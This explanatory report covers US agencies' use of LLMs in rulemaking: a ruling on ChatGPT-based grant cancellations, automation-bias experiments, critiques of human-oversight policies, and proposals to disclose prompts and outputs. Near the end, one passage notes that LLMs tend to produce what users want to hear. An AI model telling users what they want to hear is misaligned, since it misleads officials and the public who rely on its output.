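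McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. It had to rescind the termination letters but did not have to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported that it was not clear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal. Ascher mentioned no appeal or stay in July. An appeal might well be decided on jurisdiction rather than on the use of ChatGPT. The government argued that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the United States. McMahon rejected this because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority.

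### How much would apply to a regulation

The opinion doesn't bind other judges, and it concerns grants rather than rules. Suppose the housing department repeals the October boiler test because an LLM wrongly reported that Congress had never authorised it. McMahon's reasoning on responsibility would easily apply, so the department could not excuse the mistake by blaming the LLM. But this would add little to existing law, because courts already hold an agency to its published reasons.

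The constitutional holdings would rarely help in challenges to regulations. Repealing the boiler rule, for example, doesn't punish anyone's speech or classify anyone by race. The holdings might matter if an agency told a tool to disregard comments that mention race, as Jonathan Walter feared.

The holding about authority could also apply to some rules. Congress usually names the official who may issue a regulation, and if DOGE staff pushed through a repeal over that official's objections, opponents could argue that the wrong people had made it. They could rely on the APA, which already lets courts strike down rules that exceed an agency's statutory authority, and would not need the unusual kind of claim that McMahon allowed. Proving it would be harder than in the grants case, because McDonald had conceded in writing that the decision belonged to DOGE, and few officials are likely to do the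 same.

Fox's prompt was powerful evidence because the question itself revealed an unlawful purpose. The main question on HUD's spreadsheet is whether a statute requires a rule, and an agency may lawfully want to repeal rules that Congress never required. Even with the full SweetREX prompt, a challenger would still have to show that HUD had misread the law, ignored evidence or explained itself badly.

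Any judge can see that "#DEI" is not an explanation, but a flaw is harder to spot in a rule's long, fluent preamble. Most rules go through public comment, though. The form letter cancelling the whaling museum's grant didn't mention DEI and took effect at once. If NEH had first had to publish ChatGPT's rationale as a proposal, the museum could have answered it.

An earlier order about the administrative record is the part of the case closest to rulemaking. The government initially gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record must contain everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, and allowed the plaintiffs to search for more. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on ChatGPT. The same principle applies to the record behind a rule, but a challenger would first need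 grounds to suspect that something was missing. Because of the stockyard cases, she could also rarely question officials the way the plaintiffs questioned Fox.

Ascher calls the case a "handbook of what not to do" for agencies. He thinks agencies can use LLMs to help review research, set out competing views and find weaknesses in draft rules, but should do so only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. This is sensible advice, but McMahon did not make it a legal requirement. Even if Fox had read every application and carefully checked every answer, the cancellations would still have been unconstitutional, because he chose the grants on an unconstitutional basis.

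## Experiments on whether officials defer to machine advice

As far as anyone could show, Justin Fox never overruled ChatGPT to save a grant. But he was looking for grants to cancel, so his case doesn't show whether an official who wants to decide carefully would defer to a machine. Experiments can come closer to answering this, because researchers can give deliberately wrong advice to randomly chosen participants and measure how they respond.

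Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to defer to machine advice, in pilots, doctors and soldiers long before LLMs existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises two reviews of that research. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey traced the bias to limited attention and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research mainly on systems that advise doctors, and showed that relying on them too heavily may lead people to adopt wrong judgments. LLMs may make this worse because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

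### Algorithms and human experts in the Netherlands

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for automation bias and for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They later argued in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence* that research on AI in government needs to take such biases seriously.

In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The researchers found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

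A second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. This time the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias, but the selective adherence did not replicate. The researchers attribute this to timing. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, so civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public in other ways, such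 as their training or their fear of appearing prejudiced. The researchers later planned a study of whether people become less selective if they know in advance that they will have to account for their decision.

These results offer limited reassurance about automation bias, because a participant who accepted bad advice equally from the algorithm and the expert would show no bias by this measure. The comparison is still useful for rulemaking, because officials have always relied on staff. It suggests that an official might defer to a tool no more than she already defers to an analyst, but not that she would catch a bad recommendation from either.

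### Good and bad advice in hiring and lending

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some got a system programmed to be fair, and others got a generic one that discriminated.

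Gaudeul and colleagues reported in a conference abstract that participants followed an AI system's recommendations in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. The European Commission reported that participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness in interviews, and it saw a need for guidance on when to override AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

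These professionals rejected 45% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving whatever the systems advised. But they rejected the fair system's advice as often as the discriminatory system's, so their review did not filter out the discrimination. Frequent disagreement with a tool is therefore little evidence that officials catch its errors, unless they disagree more often when the tool is wrong.

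### Doctors and planted errors

The clearest measurements of how professionals handle an LLM's mistakes come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 doctors recruited in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically.

Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. The other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients. Three other doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify*, the scoring guide was designed to detect uncritical acceptance of false information.

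| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The averages understate the effect of a bad recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had good ones. If the doctors in that group did as well as the others on those three cases, their first-choice diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the flawed cases:

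2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7

By this rough estimate, they got about three in five of the flawed cases right. But NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the bad advice. Those who did see it may have been misled more often than the estimate suggests.

The trial adds to the older research by showing that LLM errors can mislead professionals even when they have been trained and are free to ignore the advice. This matters for agencies because ACUS recommended training for staff who use algorithmic tools. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the doctors might have done even worse without the course.

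It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. No group got the same errors from a human colleague, either. The Dutch results suggest that a confident but mistaken specialist might have misled the doctors just as badly.

The error rate was also unrealistically high. Few agencies would knowingly buy a tool that is wrong half the time, and newer LLMs may make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o. But reviewers may read recommendations less carefully after seeing many correct ones in a row.

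### How many errors get through

Suppose an agency's tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% of them are wrong. If officials catch half of the wrong ones, 50 errors remain:

1,000 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.50) = 50

The share they catch probably depends on how much time they have. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made this point about human overseers in the Financial Times, saying that they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases, as his university's Ford School (2025) noted. The catch rates below are invented, but they show what is at stake:

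| Time per recommendation | Total time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 80% | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 50% | 50 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 20% | 80 |
| 30 seconds | 8 hours | 5% | 95 |

On these figures, going from 10 minutes to 30 takes an extra 333 hours and catches 30 more errors, or about 11 hours per error. That would be worthwhile for rules like the October boiler test, but not for misspelt words.

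Officials also reject some correct recommendations. Suppose that, spending 10 minutes on each, they reject 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 correct ones. They accept the other 905, of which 50 (5.5%) are wrong. An official who rejected 95 recommendations at random would also accept 905, but about 90 of those would be wrong. A report that gives only the number of rejections would show no difference between the two reviews.

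A faster tool can also cancel out the benefit of careful review. If 10% of the roughly 100,000 removals that DOGE hoped for were wrong and officials caught half of the mistakes, 5,000 wrongful removals would still go ahead.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without finding out how many errors that person would catch. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which a law journal published in 2022. He divided them into three groups:

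- Twenty restrict decisions that an algorithm makes "solely" by itself.
- Fourteen require that people have discretion, so that they can depart from the algorithm's advice.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing. On HUD's spreadsheet, for example, selecting AGREE might be enough. Requiring discretion is stricter, but the European professionals had it and still followed fair and biased advice equally often. Requiring "meaningful" involvement comes closest to what people want from oversight, but it doesn't help much unless somebody specifies what the reviewer must be able to do.

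Green mainly objects that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. They are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm is, so they sometimes follow it when it is wrong and override it when it is right. He adds that the policies give governments a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a flawed tool because a person will check it, and then blame that person, or the tool, when something goes wrong.

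An unreliable human check is better than none if the agency would have used the tool anyway, because catching 50 of 100 errors is worthwhile. But if the agency would have rejected the tool without the promise of human review, the other 50 errors result from that promise. Which comparison is right depends on the agency. HUD's leaders, for instance, might well have wanted SweetREX even without a promise that staff would make all the decisions.

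Defenders of these tools can also point out that people make mistakes without them. If a department's staff would have wrongly repealed 80 rules on their own, a tool that leaves 50 errors after human review is an improvement. Green's evidence doesn't rule this out, but it means the department should count the errors made with and without the tool instead of assuming that human review makes the tool safe.

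*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* accepts much of Green's diagnosis and notes that overseers may lack the necessary competence or have harmful incentives. It proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will fail, much as democracies limit the power of officials instead of trusting them. It also distinguishes between a person who takes part in making a decision and one who corrects it after the machine has made it. The law treats the official who signs a regulation as taking part in the decision, but a reviewer who only looks for mistakes in a list of repeals is correcting a decision already made.

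Green proposes a two-stage process that would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the tool only after democratic approval. Notice and comment is one of Green's models for this second stage.

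This would have forced HUD to publish evidence on SweetREX's accuracy, and on how well its reviewers caught mistakes, before anyone used the tool to recommend repeals. It would also take time, and a full public review seems excessive for a program that only finds broken citations. A more practical version might require more evidence for tools that recommend policy. The agency would also have to decide how much to retest when the supplier replaces the LLM, because its errors and how it explains them may change.

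### Safeguards for the reviewer

Some of the researchers who ran the first trial with doctors have since tested a safeguard. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and saw a percentage and a red, amber or green light for each case. The light was based on ratings from three LLMs from different families.

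The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. The improvement is about half as large as the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Because the doctors got both kinds of warning together, it is unclear which one helped.

This kind of traffic light might work less well on an LLM's natural mistakes than on planted ones. Three other LLMs may easily detect a wrong diagnosis that the researchers inserted. But if ChatGPT misreads a statute because the wording is misleading, the others may misread it the same way and turn the light green. In rulemaking, the method best suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether a statute requires smoke alarms. Three LLMs could also agree that the boiler test costs too much, but an official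 would be wrong to treat their agreement as a measure of accuracy.

Another safeguard is to have people decide before they see the advice. Green discusses this approach, which has reduced over-reliance in experiments but not eliminated it. At HUD, the reviewer would read the boiler rule and write down whether she would keep it and why before seeing the tool's NO.

Reviewers who decide before seeing the tool's answer have to do the work the tool was supposed to save. An agency could limit this to a random sample and compare the results. If reviewers who decide first want to keep 40% of the rules that the tool would delete, but reviewers who see the tool's answer first want to keep only 5%, the tool is strongly influencing the second group. The comparison wouldn't show which group is right, but it would show that officials agree with the tool partly because they see its answer first.

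Agencies could also plant errors themselves, to measure the share that reviewers catch and to keep reviewers alert. Suppose an agency adds 20 known errors to 1,000 recommendations and the reviewers find 12. Its best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, although with only 20 errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The agency would have to remove the planted errors afterwards so that it doesn't repeal a rule because of one. And if the planted errors are obvious, such as a citation to a statute that doesn't exist, a high catch rate would be weak evidence that reviewers catch subtler ones.

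It would be even easier to require the same effort for agreeing and disagreeing. SweetREX's form required more writing to reject a deletion than to accept it, and HUD could require two sentences either way. It could also try this on a randomly chosen half of the regulations and see whether reviewers keep more of them than of the other half. If they did, at least some of the original deletions had depended on the form rather than on anyone's opinion of the rule. But requiring more writing doesn't guarantee more thought, since a reviewer can ask an LLM to write both sentences.

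### From one patient to a regulation

In the experiments with doctors, one person had about twelve minutes per case, and the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong. A regulation may take months to prepare, engineers, economists, lawyers and OIRA may all read it, and many of the questions it involves have no single right answer. The results therefore can't be applied directly to officials, who might do better or worse than the doctors.

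Several reviewers should catch more errors than one. If five offices each caught half of the errors that reached them, and their chances of missing an error were independent, only about 3 of 100 errors would survive:

100 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 3

But the offices all read the same draft. If Gemini leaves out the option of inspecting old valves more often than new ones, none of the five will see the omission, and each may assume that another office has considered the alternatives. In the worst case, the last four offices find nothing that the first one missed, and 50 errors remain. The true figure for most drafts is probably somewhere in between, and it depends on whether the offices check different things. An engineer who checks the draft against failure records and a lawyer who checks it against the statute are more useful than two people who proofread the same preamble.

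Having more time may also help less than it seems to, because a draft can spend three months at an agency while each reviewer gets only an afternoon with it. Doctors often find out whether a patient recovers, whereas officials may never learn that a repeal caused harm, or may have changed jobs by the time the harm is known. Officials therefore have fewer chances to discover that they trust a tool too much.

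Academic peer review is a closer parallel, because several people assess one long document and often reasonably disagree. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised trial at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, between January and April 2026. The researchers assigned 1,008 reviewers to a conservative policy on using LLMs and 912 to a permissive one. They then compared the two groups' reviews of each of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

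If reviewers under one policy consistently give the same papers higher marks, the policy has probably affected their judgment, even if nobody knows what marks the papers deserved. But this design compares policies on LLMs rather than actual use, since a reviewer under the permissive policy could still work without one. Every reviewer in the trial had been willing to work under either policy, so the results may not apply to people who strongly prefer one. And peer reviewers assess a document that somebody else wrote, whereas an official may be using an LLM to write the regulation she will later approve.

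An agency could adapt the method to drafting rules. The Transportation Department could give twenty engineers the same records of valve failures, and give ten of them Gemini's draft as well. All twenty would then list the inspection schedules they wanted to compare. If most engineers without the draft suggested basing the interval on a valve's age, and hardly any of those with it did, the department would know the draft had narrowed their thinking, without having to decide which schedule was best.

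## Whether agencies must say that a tool was used

Congress requires agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI tools, but agencies don't have to say which regulations a tool helped them write. If an LLM wrote the case for repealing a boiler rule, tenants affected by the repeal might never find out that it did.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State, sees undisclosed use of AI as a problem for the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), because litigants can't challenge a use they don't know about. In the abstract that Legal Theory Blog reproduced, she doubts that current law can "hold the line" under these conditions.

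The public has never known exactly who writes a regulation. Agencies don't usually name the staff who worked on it or say whether an outside interest supplied some of the wording. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing. The use of contractors had already weakened that assumption. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warned that contractors who help write rules may have conflicts of interest and may leave an agency less able to do the work itself, though they accepted that some agencies lack the staff to manage alone. Hiring a contractor at least creates a contract, but an official who pastes a question into a chatbot may leave no record that an outsider could find.

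### Helping with a rule and writing its reasons

In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling goes through increasingly ambitious proposals, from finding rules that cite repealed statutes to having an LLM write a whole rule that an official barely reads. She thinks many uses are good, but that agencies shouldn't outsource their preambles and regulatory analysis to anyone, whether a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine.

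Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, argues that an official with a duty to reason can violate it by letting someone else do the writing, because writing exposes bad arguments. A judge may feel sure of a result and then discover, while drafting the opinion, that it "doesn't write". The duty falls on the agency as a whole, so a cabinet secretary may sign what her staff wrote. But Dooling doesn't think it is enough for staff to edit an outside draft, because busy people tend to accept the framing in front of them.

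In the valve example, an engineer who had to write the case for 24 months herself would probably notice that she had no failure records, but she could miss this if she only edited Gemini's sentence about modern valves. Still, a ban on edited drafts seems too broad for routine preamble passages, such as those explaining why a paperwork law doesn't apply. The essay *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* would instead let an LLM write text for public documents if staff properly review it.

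Dooling's position also gives agencies a reason not to disclose that they used a tool. If editing a generated preamble breaches the duty to reason, an agency that discloses doing so admits a breach.

### What could overcome the presumption of regularity

The presumption of regularity makes it easier for agencies not to disclose that they used a tool. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes the presumption as extending to what an agency says about its process, record and reasons. If the valve proposal states that the department considered 36 months, a court will normally believe it.

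A challenger might try to overcome the presumption with a leaked email, or by showing that the preamble cites a study that doesn't exist. The invented study would show that nobody had checked the reference, but it wouldn't prove that a tool had produced it, since a careless person could also have made it up.

Timing can also be evidence that an agency's stated reason was not its real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that the department had decided to add the question before looking for a reason. Ascher and Lewis warn in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency which rubber-stamps an LLM's proposal also risks a finding that its reasons are "contrived". But an official may lawfully prefer an outcome before she writes the reasons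 for it. A challenger would have to show that the stated reasons played no real part in the decision, which would be very hard without the prompts given to the LLM.

Kranz wrote in July 2025 that courts were already questioning the federal government's rationales. One contributor to the law blog Notice & Comment thinks that learning an agency used AI could lead an already suspicious judge to rule against it. If so, an agency that discloses its use of an LLM may do worse in court than one that hides it. Requiring agencies to state in every rule whether they used an LLM, even when they did not, would reduce this disadvantage. An agency that hid its use would also have to make a false statement, which would be strong evidence of bad faith if discovered.

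### Asking the agency directly

Jordan Ascher argues that agencies may already have to disclose some information about their use of algorithmic tools, because the courts' rules on computer models require an agency to reveal its method. Disclosure would also let outsiders with technical knowledge find flaws in a tool or suggest better ways to use it.

In 2025 his organisation, Governing for Impact, tested a cheap way to get it. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, had proposed a rule on a new category of civil servants, "Schedule Policy/Career". Governing for Impact submitted a comment with eleven questions. As Ascher lists them, they included:

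- whether the agency had used AI in the rulemaking, and how
- which product it had used, and how it had chosen and bought it
- what data the developer had trained it on
- what prompts staff had entered and what outputs they had received
- what staff had done with the outputs and how they had checked them
- whether anyone outside the agency had developed or used the AI

Anyone can send such a comment for free. Ascher thinks an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to the legal and policy arguments in it, although he concedes the APA may not require agencies to disclose every use. The agency could respond by explaining why it doesn't have to answer. If it does answer, it will normally do so in the final rule, too late for public comment.

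### A statement in the preamble

An agency could avoid this delay by describing its use of AI in the proposal. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency relying on an LLM must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable. They are writing about an extreme case, in which officials approve generated rules with hardly any review, and they leave open how much of this applies to lighter uses.

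A useful statement about the valve proposal might read, "An engineer asked Gemini for ways to reduce inspection costs. It suggested a 24-month interval, which she compared with the failure records of 400 valves." People could then ask for the records. If the statement were only "The Department used AI tools in preparing this document," they would have almost no details to follow up.

Which product an agency used can matter too. Government Executive reported that J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told the July panel he was worried about agencies using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, because its output might be biased. There can also be conflicts of interest like those Dooling and Potter found with contractors. Google's parent company owns Waymo, a driverless taxi firm that the Transportation Department regulates. Someone commenting on a rule for driverless cars would want to know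 if Google's Gemini had drafted it, though nothing suggests that Gemini favours Waymo.

Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but because agencies use it anyway, the group has turned to "harm reduction", starting with disclosure (Skerry, 2026, *Don't Believe the Hype*). It wants agencies to disclose which AI they use, when and how, to explain in plain language how the system affects the public, and to label every document that AI produced "in whole or in part". It also wants public reports that compare AI systems with human alternatives.

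The comparisons would be more useful than the labels. If agencies use the same label for notices an LLM proofread and notices it wrote, most federal documents may soon have the label and readers will ignore it. A label that named the LLM's task would avoid this.

### Prompts and outputs in the record

The most informative option is to put the prompts and outputs in the administrative record. The essay on first principles recommends that policymakers and lawyers see the prompts whenever they review an LLM's output, because LLMs tend to produce what the user wants to hear. Judges and commenters would benefit for the same reason. They could see, for example, that an official had asked only for a longer inspection interval.

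They could also compare the first output with the published rule. If the 24 months, the remote inspections and the sentence about modern valves all appear unchanged in the rule, they could fairly ask what the officials decided. The match wouldn't prove that the officials decided nothing, since an engineer might have investigated each point and agreed with it. The record would also need to include the outputs that staff rejected, because otherwise an official could ask the same question ten times and keep only the answer she liked.

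Summaries of public comments belong in the record too, because nobody can show that a summary is skewed without seeing it. Ascher and Lewis point out that the D.C. Circuit has warned agencies against depending on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments. The summary that left out the snow in the roof example might be one.

### Privilege, cost and the published reasons

Agencies can object that prompts are part of their internal deliberations. HUD cited "deliberative AI input" when it withheld SweetREX documents from Democracy Forward. The case law on rulemaking gives this argument some support. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that, unless a challenger shows bad faith, an agency can normally leave deliberative documents out of the administrative record and doesn't have to list them.

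This protection lets officials ask an LLM for the strongest objections to their own rule without giving the answer to their opponents. That is a reason to keep some prompts private, but an agency can say that Gemini drafted the preamble without publishing any of them. It is also a weak reason to withhold output that appears word for word in the rule, because the agency has already published the text and only its origin is secret. Courts don't usually protect a staff memo that an agency has expressly adopted as its explanation, and a generated passage that an official signs is fairly similar.

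The amount of work disclosure takes depends mostly on how much a lawyer has to read. Suppose staff enter 300 prompts while preparing the valve rule, and a lawyer needs two minutes to check each exchange for confidential material. The review would take ten hours, which is modest for a rule that binds a whole industry but excessive if the prompts were about punctuation. An agency could therefore keep every exchange and publish only those that affected the rule's requirements or the reasons for them. Keeping them all takes little effort, as long as Transportation Department staff save them before they are deleted after seven days.

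Courts look for the rationale the agency had at the time, as *Regulatory History and Judicial Review* (Phillips and Moffa, 2026) explains. This counts against a more fundamental objection to disclosure, that only the published reasons matter, regardless of who wrote them.

The published text can't show whether the agency actually had that rationale, because a preamble that Gemini writes the day before publication looks the same as one that records months of argument. Phillips and Moffa also think preambles have grown far beyond the "concise general statement" that the APA requires. They propose that agencies supplement these preambles with memoranda, emails and even affidavits that reveal their reasons at the time. Such records could help an agency that uses LLMs. The department could produce a dated email, sent before anyone opened Gemini, in which an engineer argued in favor of 24 months.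 But it could also select only the emails that helped its case, and a judge might then reasonably ask for the prompts.

### What agencies already have to publish

The yearly lists come from the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, which requires an inventory of each agency's current and planned AI uses. EPA's inventory for 2025, published in February 2026 and updated in April, has 82 entries, some of which aren't public. The National Law Review described several that are relevant to regulation:

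| Use at EPA | Stage | Did EPA rate it high-impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which large producers of hazardous waste to inspect | In use | Yes |
| Look for violations of lead paint rules in photos, videos and leases | Not yet in use | Yes |
| Summarise public comments and draft responses in Region 8 | Pilot | No |
| Find "substantive material" in comments on proposed rules | Not yet in use | No |
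| Rank scientific studies for reviews of national air quality standards | In use | No |

The last entry may matter most for rulemaking, although it has attracted less attention than the comment tools. If the tool ranks a study near the bottom, EPA's scientists may spend little time on that study when they decide how much pollution is safe.

An inventory entry shows that a tool exists, what it is for and how far along it is. None of the descriptions in the National Law Review names a particular rule or gives the share of outputs that staff changed. A resident of Colorado, which is in Region 8, could learn from the inventory that an LLM might process her comment, but not whether one did.

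The Treasury Department has reported a tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft the documents, according to the essay on first principles. A taxpayer who reads this can ask about the tool but would have to guess which of the department's proposals came from it. HUD's inventory doesn't mention SweetREX, so people can't assume that such inventories are complete.

The lists are also slow. On EPA's timetable, a tool that an agency first used in January 2026 wouldn't appear until early 2027, possibly after a rule that the agency wrote with its help had taken effect.

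### "High-impact" tools under M-25-21

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025, encourages agencies to use more AI but imposes extra duties for "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services. For these uses, the agency must test the tool before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal.

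Writing and repealing regulations are not on the memorandum's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, so whether this use qualifies depends on the words "principal basis". Gemini's output would be a principal basis for a binding safety rule if Gemini came up with the 24-month interval and officials approved it without looking for evidence, but not if engineers chose the interval and Gemini only wrote it up.

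The agency makes this judgment itself, as EPA did for the Region 8 comment tool. The test is somewhat circular, because an agency that says its officials make the decisions can avoid the oversight requirements that might show whether they do. EPA's officials may well make the decisions in Region 8, but the rating isn't evidence that they do. Even a high-impact rating wouldn't require the agency to mention the tool in the rule.

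### What a purchased model leaves unknown

Even a willing agency may be unable to answer some of Ascher's questions. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, a regulatory policy group, write in *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment) that SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, so the government is unlikely to know fully how Gemini's developer trained it.

Goodwin and Salem argue that this conflicts with the *State Farm* test, which bars agencies from relying on factors that Congress didn't intend them to consider. LLMs learn partly from internet forums and comment sections, which contain racist and sexist material. If such material influences a recommendation, the agency has relied on an improper factor without knowing it. They therefore think that agencies and courts need at least some information about how the model was trained.

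Purchasing law makes this information hard to get. Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the procedure for commercial products, which they must use where suitable products exist. Under Part 12, the government gets roughly the same terms as any other customer. It can ask for training data or audit logs, but the seller can refuse. Budget office memoranda on buying AI don't bind contractors directly. In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that would bind them on matters such as control of data and "woke AI", and technology companies objected. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead, which takes longer but lets them negotiate special terms.

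Their description of the purchasing rules is useful, but they go too far in claiming that agencies generally can't buy a model for rulemaking under Part 12 and also comply with the APA. Knowing that an LLM learned from racist forums wouldn't show whether those forums affected its advice on boilers. Courts ask what the agency relied on in the decision under review, not what a human analyst has read over her lifetime.

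Tests of the output can often answer that better. Suppose HUD gives SweetREX two grant rules that are identical except that one is for tribal areas and the other is for rural counties. If the tool repeatedly recommends repealing only the tribal one, HUD has strong evidence of a problem, whatever the training data contained. In Goodwin and Salem's own example, Amazon abandoned an AI hiring tool because it rated candidates with an obvious gender bias. Amazon had trained it on applications to the company, so knowing the data didn't prevent the bias. The example is also a reason to be cautious about the suggestion, in another post on Notice & Comment, that a tool trained on an agency's own data is safer because staff can review the inputs.

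An agency still needs to know when a model's training data ends, because the model may not reflect a recent change in the law. It also needs to know whether that data includes the answers to a test. If HUD checks an LLM's summary of an old comment file against its own published analysis, the LLM may do well only because that analysis was in its training data. The agency could avoid this by testing the LLM on comments that HUD had never published.

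Even with full access to the data, a court wouldn't know how a model reached a particular result, a problem Lauren McFerran raised at the July panel. For a legal claim, an agency can have a lawyer independently establish what the statute requires, but it has to rely much more on tests when a model ranks thousands of studies.

### Lawsuits and proposals up to December 2026

Two lawsuits from October 2025 could reveal more about how agencies use AI in rulemaking. Skerry reported that Democracy Forward's suit against HUD and three other agencies was still unresolved in May. The National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education, which it believes used AI to review and answer public comments. Both groups are seeking records, so they could win without a court deciding whether the APA requires an agency to disclose that it used AI in a rulemaking.

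In Congress, the Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review Act (H.R. 67) would build AI into agencies' reviews of existing rules and add it as a tool for assessing mass comments. Public Citizen opposes the bill and expects it to encourage agencies to weaken rules. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

On 26 October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) asked for views on how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including their use of algorithmic tools, according to Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026). ACUS's 2023 advice on disclosure covered tools for reviewing existing rules, so ACUS could use the new study to recommend that agencies also disclose how they sort comments.

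Congressional committees may get answers sooner. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and lawmakers have promised to investigate AI companies and government technology, among other subjects, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, a committee could demand the full SweetREX prompt. The exemption HUD used against Democracy Forward doesn't let an agency withhold information from Congress, although the president could still try to claim executive privilege.
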